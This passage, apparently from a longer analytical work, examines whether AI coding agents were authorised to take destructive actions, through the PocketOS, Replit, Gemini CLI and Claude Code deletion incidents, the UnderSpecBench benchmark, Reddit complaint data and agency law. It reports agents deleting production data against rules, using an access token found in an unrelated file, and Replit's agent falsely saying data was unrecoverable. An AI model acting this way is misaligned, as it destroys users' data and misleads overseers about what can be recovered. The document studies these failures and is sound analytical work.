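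The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day. He writes that the AI agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details, and decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk in Railway's cloud.

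The AI agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for a program, to delete the volume. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and Crane says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. The AI agent sent Railway a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held both the production data and its backups, and the command deleted all of it in nine seconds.

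PocketOS used a three-month-old copy of its data, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, which had kept separate disaster backups at another site, later restored the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team did so within 30 minutes of contacting Crane (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026).

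### What the user had asked for

Crane's post quotes the command that deleted the volume but not the instruction that began the task, and press accounts of that instruction conflict. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes a routine "infrastructure optimisation" in which the AI agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". The article attributes this account to Crane, whose post contains no such command. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted routine task, which is consistent with either account.

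Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane that nobody had told the AI agent to delete a database. The agreement is some evidence for Crane's claim, because Railway had some interest in blaming its customer. But Railway would have seen only the command that reached its servers, not the conversation in Cursor, and Abdelwahab may have taken the point from Crane. Crane's version is the better supported of the two, though only the original instruction could settle the matter.

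The classes depend partly on which version is right.

| Choice | If the task didn't mention deletion | If the user said to "clean up unused resources" |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a volume at all | Forbidden | Specified, for unused volumes |
| Using a token from an unrelated file | Open | Open |
| Picking the volume with the live data | Forbidden | Forbidden |

According to Crane, the limit on deleting came from a standing rule against destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly asks for them. Crane says this is consistent with both Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules, so the deployer and the user had each supplied it. The rule seems best read as forbidding the deletion of the cloud volume too, because it would be odd to protect the code from irreversible loss and leave the whole database unprotected. A literal reader could still call the deletion open,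 since git is a program for tracking changes to code and deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command.

If the user did ask for a clean-up, that request falls under the rule's exception, but the live volume was still off limits because it was in use. Although press accounts conflict on whether the user wanted anything deleted, the user did not ask for the production database to be deleted in either version.

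The token is harder to classify. Crane had a purpose in mind for it, but he doesn't report writing that down anywhere the AI agent could have read it. Unlike the key in the cloud-bill example, the token belonged to the user's own company. The table doesn't need a row for the loss of the backups, because that followed from how Railway stored them and the AI agent made no separate choice about it.

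Yao's questions lead to a similar answer. By Crane's account, the agent was pursuing a human goal and tried to clear an obstacle to it by deleting a volume, although Crane doesn't explain how that could have fixed a credential mismatch. The deletion also crossed a high-risk boundary, since the command offered no way to undo it and many other businesses relied on the data.

Whether the AI agent was permitted to use the token depends on what counts as giving permission. Cooper described a customer's AI "granted" a token with full permissions, while his colleague Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine. The token worked, but that shows only what the agent was able to do. By Yao's test, then, using the token was an unauthorised means to the user's goal.

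### Judging the incident as a whole

Most of the public argument was about who was to blame for the incident as a whole. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, quotes a popular post on X that called it "100% this guy's fault", and calls this harsh but "not entirely wrong". A commenter on Hacker News blamed Crane for giving unpredictable software root access (unrestricted control). The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* treats the poorly supervised AI agent as only one cause of the disaster.

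Crane replied that PocketOS had admitted its mistake of keeping a production key on a computer. In the reply, quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, he compares himself to a driver who paid for airbags that turned out not to exist.

Railway accepted part of the criticism. Abdelwahab concedes that its process for creating tokens didn't make clear which level of access to pick. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the command the AI agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that command. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

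These views conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different steps. PocketOS chose to keep the token on a computer, and Railway chose to let one command delete a volume immediately, but neither chose to delete this volume. Crane may have been careless with the token without authoring what the AI agent did with it.

Yao divides up another incident in the same way. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about the work. Yao treats those instructions as ordinary delegation, the writing of the attack as drift away from the operator's goal, and its publication as a further step that called for confirmation. Because the three steps differ in these ways, a single verdict on the incident would not fit all of them.

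### Reading the result back into the instruction

Knowing how a run ended can distort a judge's reading of what the user asked for. Because the cloud bill came to exactly $2,000, cancelling the support contract looks like part of the request. Deleting one of the disks looks like something the user had prohibited, because that disk held the only copy of some old accounts.

The remedy is to classify each choice using only the record up to that point, and then to ask whether the classification would be the same if things had turned out differently. It is fair to use facts that the AI agent could have discovered at the time, such as what was on the disks, but not later luck. Railway's recovery of the data greatly reduced the harm to PocketOS, but it didn't make the deletion any more or less the user's choice.

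### The AI agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the AI agent to explain why it had acted as it did. The agent listed rules it had broken, wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and added, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane calls this a confession and treats it as the AI agent's testimony about what went wrong.

A language model produces an explanation as it does any other output, from the text in its prompt. By then the prompt would normally include the standing rules, the deletion command and a question asking the model to explain itself. The model can write a fluent admission of fault from that text, whatever actually led to the command. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks how anyone who had just seen a chatbot contribute to a major mistake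 could expect it to assign blame accurately.

PC Gamer took the confession to mean that the AI "knew" it was breaking its guidelines and went ahead anyway. But the same message includes "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it". Readers could cite the message as evidence of either a knowing violation or a blunder.

A judge can still use the parts of the confession that can be checked. The AI agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation, and the log should show whether it opened those pages. It also wrote that Crane had never asked it to delete anything, which a judge could check against the instruction. But a judge can't confirm from a message written afterwards that the agent guessed the deletion would stay within staging, because that claim is about why it acted.

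Any reasoning the model wrote before sending the command would be better evidence than a later explanation, because that text was part of the model's input when it produced the command and could have influenced the result. But this reasoning may leave out whatever in the network led to the deletion command.

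## What AI agents do when instructions leave gaps

The PocketOS deletion shows how one AI agent filled one gap, but to know what to expect in general, a user would need evidence of how agents usually behave when an instruction runs out. Incident reports are a limited guide, partly because only disasters reach the press and partly because the reports group together different kinds of behavior. Some agents break a clear rule, which isn't filling a gap. Others choose a bad method when the user didn't specify one, or carry on after a step has failed because nobody told them what to do in that case.

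### Replit: breaking a clear rule

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software startup community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but that it deleted his live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

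The deletion was a choice that Lemkin's instructions forbade, so no gap in them explains it. A ban on changing code might not cover data if read literally, much as the git rule at PocketOS didn't mention cloud volumes. But Lemkin had given other instructions too. Fortune describes a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems, and SFist (2025) quotes a standing order to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

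The AI agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state and reverses changes to its database. Jack Vanlightly writes on his blog that Lemkin ran the rollback against the AI agent's advice and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could still recover.

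The press accounts rest mainly on Lemkin's posts. His screenshots are good evidence of what the AI agent wrote afterwards, including that it had "panicked", but they are poor evidence of why it ran the command, for the same reason that the PocketOS "confession" is.

### Gemini CLI: carrying on after a failed step

A few days later, Anuraag Gupta lost his files to Gemini CLI, Google's AI agent for the command line. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes him calling himself a "curious product manager" trying out "vibe coding", or describing software to an AI agent instead of writing it.

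*Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, from the AI Incident Database's public collection of reported AI failures, describes a user named Gupta asking an AI agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent replied that it couldn't rename a folder it was working inside, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent went on as if it had worked. According to the report, the moves then overwrote all but one file. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each one would have replaced the one before.

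Gupta had specified the move but not the order of the steps, and the AI agent's workaround was a sensible way to fill that gap. The trouble came because the instructions also didn't cover what to do if a step failed. Few people would think to add "stop if a command doesn't work" to a request to tidy a folder. The moves the agent chose destroyed files because the folder wasn't there, but it's doubtful that the agent chose to overwrite anything.

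This case has better evidence than Replit's. Gupta reported the problem on GitHub, and an editor's note in the AI Incident Database links to a "purported" record of the full session. Gupta supplied that record himself, but anyone can compare his request with the commands that followed.

### Claude Code: an open method and 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of their working files in 103 seconds, a claim TechRadar covered in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The developer had given it eleven repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. The eleventh involved replacing an old "mirror", a copy of the files for testing,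 with a new one.

Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report, explains that Claude Code wrote its own script to remove the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another place on the computer, in this case the live files. The script had a safeguard against following symbolic links, another kind of pointer, but it didn't work on junctions. The script deleted 55,550 files, only 7,332 of which belonged to the mirror, and destroyed the stored history that the developer could have used to rebuild the rest.

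The user had forbidden any change to the originals and left open how to clear the mirror. The AI agent's script was one way to clear it, but running it broke the ban. The script included a safeguard, which suggests that the AI agent meant it to stay inside the mirror. At Replit, obeying the rule would have prevented the loss. Here, the AI agent also needed to know how junctions work in order to obey it.

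The evidence is weak. All the accounts go back to a single Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the fact that the articles give the same figures adds little support.

### The Swedish television series

On 15 October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. The story came from the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, who claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had wiped the finished edit. Tom's Hardware found no report of what the agent was supposed to be doing there, so we can't tell whether its instructions forbade the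 deletion or left it open.

The edited season of the Swedish reality show The Challenge may not have been deleted by an AI agent. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, changed its account. TV4 first said it knew nothing about any AI. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was a failed backup. Later the same day, TV4 said its investigation had traced the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff, whose chief executive declined to comment.

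Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* described Lindqvist as stopping short of ruling out AI entirely. But Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the investigation found human error and no AI involvement. TV4 was investigating its own supplier, so its account is not independent, but it still outweighs claims from unnamed people. The case therefore shouldn't count as evidence of how AI agents behave. A judge has to establish that an AI agent made a deletion before asking whose choice it was.

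### Measuring what happens when the instruction is vague

News stories don't cover AI agents that guessed correctly or stopped to ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces UnderSpecBench, a set of tests that change the instruction and keep everything else the same.

The benchmark has 69 families of tasks from the daily work of running software, such as deleting stale branches (old lines of work in a code project), rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. For each one they wrote a fully explicit instruction and derived 31 variants, which gives 2,208 prompts. The variants differ along three axes:

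- *Intent clarity*, with four levels, is how plainly the instruction states the action.
- *Target certainty*, with four levels, is how uniquely the instruction identifies the thing to act on. At the vague end, a phrase such as "the old one" fits several objects.
- *Blast radius*, with two levels, is how far a mistake would spread. One version places the operation on a contained system, and the other places it on a shared or production system.

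Every run took place in an isolated container with confirmation switched off, so the AI agent could execute commands without anyone's approval. A program then compared what had changed on the system with a list of what should have changed. In a *safe success*, the AI agent did the intended thing and nothing more. In a *wrong target* run, it acted on some other object. In an *overscope* run, it did more than the task required, for example by using too broad a command. Ji and colleagues call a run with either or both of these faults an *overstep*.

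Vague targets did the most damage. When the instruction named the target exactly, the AI agents acted in 70.9% of runs. Of those runs, 67.9% were safe successes and 9.6% hit a wrong target. With the vaguest targets, the agents were only a little more hesitant, acting in 59.5% of runs, but 8.6% of those runs were safe successes and 75.1% hit a wrong target. They therefore acted on a wrong target in roughly 45% of all runs with the vaguest targets (59.5% × 75.1%).

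This condition itself partly explains the low success rate, because if "the old one" fits several branches, even a skilled agent may not be able to tell which one the user meant. The more informative result is that the AI agents usually went ahead when they could have stopped and asked.

Vagueness about the action mattered less. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe successes fell from 50.9% with the clearest wording to 29.4% with the vaguest. Ji and colleagues think an AI agent can often recover from a poorly worded request if only one object fits it.

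The stakes barely changed how the AI agents behaved. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production systems, and were about as accurate in both. Most people would expect a human assistant to check more often before acting on a live system. This is a weaker test than the other two comparisons because it has only two levels, but all five configurations showed almost no difference.

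The systems the AI agent could reach mattered much more. On tasks that change one self-contained thing, such as an issue or a build file, overscope rates ran from 14.4% to 37.6% depending on the type of work. Rates were higher in systems where a change aimed at one service can affect many others, reaching 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, though the researchers treat the last figure as a trend rather than a precise estimate.

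### Two ways of counting the oversteps

Among runs in which the AI agent acted, 55.8–67.8% crossed at least one boundary. Among all runs, including those where it stopped or asked a question, 27.0–46.3% did. The paper's abstract gives the first range as the share of runs, without limiting it to those in which the agent acted. The table gives both counts, and the shares in its fifth column are the fourth column divided by the second.

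| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, among runs that acted | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
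| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

The rate over all runs is relevant to a user about to send an instruction, who wants to know how often an AI agent oversteps at all. The higher rate applies when someone is looking at a run in which the agent has already acted.

Neither rate is a forecast for ordinary use. The test gives every level of vagueness equal weight, and there is no reason to think real instructions are distributed that way. Real users may also have confirmation switched on, and a human operator would know things about the company that weren't in the container. DeepSeek-v4, which acted most often, contributed more of the scored runs, so the averages across configurations lean towards its results.

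The published rates for unfinished runs also look wrong. The paper defines every run as a safe success, an overstep or unfinished, so the three rates should add up to 100%, but for the five configurations they add up to between 115% and 121%. The columns in the table above are consistent with one another and don't depend on the faulty figures.

### When an AI agent asks

Whether an AI agent asked a question depended mainly on its model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked one in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and in 44.5% in Claude Code. DeepSeek-v4 did so in only 1.7%. Outright refusals occurred in 2.5% of runs or fewer everywhere.

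The harness also affected how often the model asked the user a question. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or a dry run without asking anything. Ji and colleagues suspect the difference depends on whether the harness includes a dedicated tool for asking the user, though they didn't test this separately. They advise choosing a harness that has one.

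The paper's figures give this advice mixed support. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, yet it overstepped in about a third of runs in both. Its rate of safe successes was lower in Codex, at 15.5% compared with 25.3% in OpenCode. Claude Haiku 4.5 also overstepped at nearly the same rate in both of its harnesses. The extra questions seem to have largely replaced correct actions, although the harnesses differ in other ways that could explain this.

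The AI agents asked more often as the target of an instruction became less certain, but vagueness about the user's aim had a less regular effect. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 30.2% of runs with the clearest intent, 63.1% at the third level and 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that a missing target leads to a question someone can answer, such as which of three branches to delete, while a vague aim offers nothing so definite to ask about. A user who gets no question therefore can't conclude that the instruction was clear.

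Four of the five configurations used small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Codex-5.1-mini, rather than the strongest that Anthropic and OpenAI offer. A larger model might ask more often or make better use of clues in the files, but it might also act more readily because it can do more. The pattern across the axes is probably a better guide to other models than the exact rates.

### What users complain about

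Reddit posts provide broader but rougher evidence. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight communities that discuss AI tools. From these they developed MANDATE, a taxonomy of 23 ways an AI agent can depart from what its user expected, excluding cases where the agent wasn't able to do the job. A language model then searched the posts and found 6,623 instances of these failures in 4,367 of them.

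Several of the categories bear on gaps and broken rules:

| Complaint about the AI agent | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed course | 763 | 11.5% |
| Acted outside the scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
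| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

Violations of instructions outnumber both expansions of scope and consequential steps taken without asking. This may reflect what users notice more than what AI agents do. A user can spot a violation by comparing the result with what they typed. If their instructions didn't cover the point, they may not realise that the agent made a choice they could complain about.

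Mittal and colleagues use the term "adherence" for the first two rows of the table, along with poor planning and failure to adapt. Complaints in this category fell from 31.43% of instances to 20.65% over the period. One explanation they offer is that models got better at following instructions, so users began handing over larger tasks. Complaints about AI agents that ran on without progress or wasted resources grew as a share of the total over the same months. Because these figures are shares, one kind of complaint can fall only because another has grown.

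These figures are shares of complaints. They don't show how often tasks go wrong, because nobody counted the tasks that went well. People tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences, and coding communities dominate the sample. Mittal and colleagues also set their classifier to avoid false alarms, so it missed about a third of the failures that human readers had identified. They used Reddit to find out what kinds of failure exist. In their separate survey of 73 users, ranking the kinds by how many participants had experienced them gave a different order from the Reddit ranking.

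### Newer models

Greater capability has not solved the problem. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in the company's tests.

OpenAI evidently took this seriously enough to hold back a product, but that decision doesn't show how often the problem occurs or whether GPT-6.1 Astra would do better or worse than the models in UnderSpecBench. Leaving an authorised scope is also a broader failure than filling a gap badly, because an AI agent can do it by ignoring a plainly stated limit, as Replit's did.

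Anthropic warned in October 2026 that models given impossible tasks may adopt strategies nobody intended, according to *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, from the Romanian outlet Observator News. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent invented information about an unsolved murder to a US police website during test tasks. The Insider reports that Anthropic's AI agents also submitted 20 false, incomplete visa applications through the State Department's site.

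People who set a goal usually assume it can be reached, so they easily overlook this kind of gap. The cloud-bill user assumed the bill could be cut to $2,000 and didn't say what to do if the acceptable savings only brought it down to $2,450. An AI agent that treats the goal as fixed then has to get the remaining $450 from cuts the user wouldn't accept.

Newer models can still make technical mistakes when carrying out a method the user left open. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "fatal variable collision" after Anthropic's harness had switched the session to Claude Opus 4.8. This error resembles the trouble with the junctions more than the broken rule at Replit.

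### Predicting the kind of choice and the particular choice

UnderSpecBench supports the legal argument that failures are foreseeable as a class, at least when an agent guesses wrong about a vague target. A user who asks an agent to delete "the old branch" when several branches fit can expect many agents to delete one without asking, and often the wrong one. The user can't predict from the benchmark which branch an agent will delete.

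How much a user can predict depends on how broadly we describe the choice. Anyone can predict that something may go wrong, but this is true of almost any task and doesn't help a user foresee a particular deletion. Hardly any user could have predicted that a cleanup script would follow 614 junctions into the live files. Useful predictions fall between these extremes. A user might predict, for example, that an AI agent will probably choose the target itself when it is uncertain, or that it won't be much more careful on a live system.

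In the cloud-bill example, the user could have predicted that the AI agent would decide which servers counted as "our". The agent's use of an access key from an old file became easier to foresee after cases like PocketOS became public. Nothing in the measurements would have led the user to expect an email in the finance chief's name.

Developers and deployers are also better placed than users to predict the kind of choice an AI agent will make. DeepSeek-v4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 differed more than twentyfold in how often they asked in the same harness, and a user who has never seen such figures can't know which sort of agent they have. Developers and deployers can run thousands of trials before they release a product, as OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests, but they can't know which branch a particular user meant.

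The user knows which resource they mean and can name it exactly. Ji and colleagues consider this the easiest precaution a user can take. It makes the agent much less likely to guess wrong, and it means the user has specified the target instead of leaving the choice open.

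## Whether the user authorised the choice

Human assistants usually fill gaps in their instructions, and they sometimes disagree later with the person who gave the instructions about whether they had the authority to do so. Courts were settling these disagreements long before AI agents existed. Under the rules they developed, an assistant can have the authority to do something that the person giving the instructions never thought of.

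The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and law professors, set out these rules in the Restatement (Third) of Agency in 2006. Courts often rely on the Restatement, although it isn't legislation.

### Actual authority

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, a human agent has *actual authority* to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the agent to do it. Under section 2.02, this authority covers acts the principal stated or implied, and acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding what to do. Lawyers call authority to do the unstated acts *implied authority*.

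Suppose a manager tells an assistant to order lunch for a meeting and privately hopes for sandwiches. The assistant has actual authority to order a reasonably priced curry, because the manager's private hope doesn't count. That authority doesn't extend to spending $4,000 on lobster, even if the assistant sincerely thinks the manager would be pleased. But if the assistant knows that this manager always means sandwiches by "lunch", the assistant has to order sandwiches.

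In *AI Agents and the Law*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl and the law professor Deven Desai give the example of a principal who tells a human agent to send a document by overnight mail for no more than $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service charges $75. The principal didn't name a service, so the agent may pick one, and Riedl and Desai think that choosing UPS would probably be reasonable given recent problems with the mail. An agent who spent $150 might have to pay the extra $50 personally.

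The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz suggests how a court might look for express and implied authority when an AI agent does the work. A typed command or a permission setting could be evidence of express authority. Implied authority could come from the user repeatedly letting the agent do a certain kind of task without stepping in. That history is good evidence only if the user knew what the agent was doing. A manager who lets an assistant order stationery every month at least sees the stationery, but a user who leaves an agent in auto mode may not notice any of the fifty files it has deleted.

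The more serious an act's consequences, the harder it is to infer authority for it. The Restatement's commentary on section 2.02 gives the examples of illegal acts, gifts of the principal's property, and side transactions with major legal effects, such as pledging that property as security. A reasonable human agent would doubt that a general instruction covered any of these.

A human agent who is unsure what the principal wants sometimes has a duty to ask. But Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that asking takes the principal's time and can defeat the purpose of delegating. Kolt describes authority as something the principal and the human agent keep working out through interpretation and interaction, rather than as a fixed mandate.

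### Apparent authority

*Apparent authority* protects outsiders. Under section 2.03, an act can bind a principal who never authorised it if the principal's own words or conduct led a third party to reasonably believe that the person acting had authority. Suppose a shop owner gives a new employee the title "purchasing manager" and privately forbids orders over $500. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit can probably hold the shop to a $600 order.

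The judge in that case would ask what the supplier could reasonably believe. We can learn almost nothing from the answer about whether the owner chose the order, and in this example the owner had expressly ruled it out.

Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects third parties to argue for apparent authority when a business puts an AI agent on its website. The firm also describes a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares, contradicting the airline's own policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable, reasoning that a company is responsible for the information on its website whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

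A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification.

### Choices 2 to 5 of the cloud bill

Suppose a human assistant had received the cloud-bill instruction and had made the same choices as the AI agent.

Moving two servers to a smaller size (choice 2) is well within the assistant's actual authority, because it is an ordinary way to cut a cloud bill and the assistant can reverse it. The answer would be different if the assistant had seen a note warning that those servers were already overloaded, since what is reasonable depends partly on what the assistant has notice of.

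Whether the assistant was authorised to delete the six disks (choice 3) depends on what the assistant had checked. Clearing out unused storage is a normal part of the job, but deletion may be permanent. The assistant could reasonably believe the user wanted the disks deleted after finding them empty, but would have had little basis for that belief without looking, even for the disks that turned out not to matter.

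The assistant has no authority to switch off the other team's server (choice 4), even though the key worked, because the user had no authority over that server to pass on. Kolt quotes the law professor Tamar Frankel's observation that people with delegated power are permitted to use it for narrower purposes than they are able to.

Choice 5, cancelling the support contract, is the hardest to judge. It lowers the monthly bill, but the user hadn't mentioned one-off costs or doing without support. Unless the cancellation was urgent, a reasonable assistant would have asked first, so it is doubtful that the agent had actual authority to cancel.

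### When the goal can't be met any other way

Without the $250 a month from choice 4, which the user had no power to authorise, cancelling the contract (choice 5) brings the bill down only to $2,250. This weakens the argument that section 2.02 covers choice 5 as an act necessary to the principal's objectives, on the ground that the bill could not have reached $2,000 without it.

The overnight document is a clearer test. Suppose the only service that can deliver it by 10 a.m. charges $150. Paying $150 is then strictly necessary to get the document there on time, but the principal has still ruled it out. The human agent's two instructions conflict, so the agent should check with the principal.

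If the principal hadn't set a limit, the human agent would have to infer one from how much the delivery seemed to matter. Most people would pay $150 to send the papers for a house sale but not a birthday card. In both cases the human agent has to work out what the principal would want, and the lack of a cheaper service is only one relevant fact.

Necessity is a much better argument for authority when the step is too small for anyone to think of mentioning. Someone sent to collect a car from another city has authority to buy fuel for the drive home, because a principal who wants the car back would hardly object. But if the only way to get the car back were to bribe a car-park attendant, the principal might prefer to leave it there.

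### Implied authority, value alignment and incomplete contracts

Computer scientists face a similar problem when a designer gives an AI system an objective that leaves out most of what the designer cares about. The system may then achieve the objective in a way the designer would hate. *Value alignment* means getting the system to act in accordance with people's values despite these gaps. Riedl and Desai compare value alignment to implied authority, and the system's specification to the principal's instructions to a human agent.

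One of Riedl and Desai's examples is a shopping AI agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. Someone sent out for groceries might have the implied authority to buy them at the best available price. Riedl and Desai note that this standard is hard to apply just after an outbreak of bird flu, when the shopper has to weigh a high price against coming home without a staple food.

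In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything, writing it all down is expensive, and some of what matters is hard to measure.

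"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" describes a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases will still walk around it, because ordinary norms and the law penalise breaking it. On this account, human contracts work despite their gaps because the people who make them share norms and can turn to courts.

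Contract law fills many gaps with default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in most of the United States, a sale can be valid even if the parties never settled a price, and the buyer then owes a reasonable one. But courts generally won't enforce a sale with no stated quantity. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that a default nobody wants can be useful because it pushes people to state what they do want. A harness that blocks all spending until the user sets a budget would have the same effect.

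Default rules are poor evidence of what anyone chose. If a buyer and seller never chose a price, a court may set a reasonable one, but that doesn't mean they chose it. Likewise, a sensible default might settle whether an AI agent may cancel a contract, but it wouldn't show that the user decided to cancel it.

### How far an AI agent resembles a human agent

Human agents usually share many of their principals' customs. An AI agent knows a lot about customs in general because its model learned from human writing, and it could probably explain why posing as the finance chief is wrong. It is less likely to know local customs, such as which team gets angry when someone else touches its servers. A human colleague learns these over months at work, but an AI agent may have only the instruction and a folder of files.

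It is also harder to find out what an AI agent understood. We can ask a human agent what they thought the manager meant, and compare the answer with what they did and said at the time. They may lie, but a court can question them under oath and punish them for lying. The PocketOS "confession" shows why an AI agent's later explanation is weaker evidence.

Kolt treats this as part of a broader problem of information asymmetry, in which the agent knows things that the principal doesn't. The Restatement addresses the problem partly by requiring human agents to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that they know or should know and that the principal would want. Kolt notes that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows", and that researchers are still working out whether AI agents report it accurately.

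The best solution is probably for a judge to ask what a competent human assistant would reasonably have understood from the same instruction, files and messages, rather than what the AI agent believed. The run log should contain most of the information the AI agent had, and section 2.02 already relies heavily on what a reasonable person would think.

Human agents also have a duty of loyalty, which limits how they may fill gaps in their instructions. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the $450 one because the company that provides the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, but a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai argue that training an AI system to be helpful, honest and harmless doesn't adequately cover this. The user authorised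 a purchase under $500, but it is hard to argue that they authorised paying an extra $25 for the company's benefit.

In a longer article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents. They use it to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for ways to do both in software. Developers can restrict software through the interfaces it uses to reach other programs, instead of relying on the incentives and penalties that can discipline a human agent. This is good advice for someone building an AI agent, but it is less help to a judge in a case like PocketOS, where the interface allowed the command.

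### Why these rules apply only by analogy

The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, so its rules on human agents apply to AI agents only by analogy. Under the commentary on section 1.04, a malfunction has the same legal consequences as that of any other instrument, even if the user didn't anticipate it. On a strict reading, the question of whether an AI agent had authority doesn't arise, just as it doesn't for a typewriter.

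Kolt considers it out of date to compare AI agents with machines that merely respond to their programming, as legal scholars once did. Asking what the user authorised still helps to decide whose choice an act was, whatever legal category the software belongs to.

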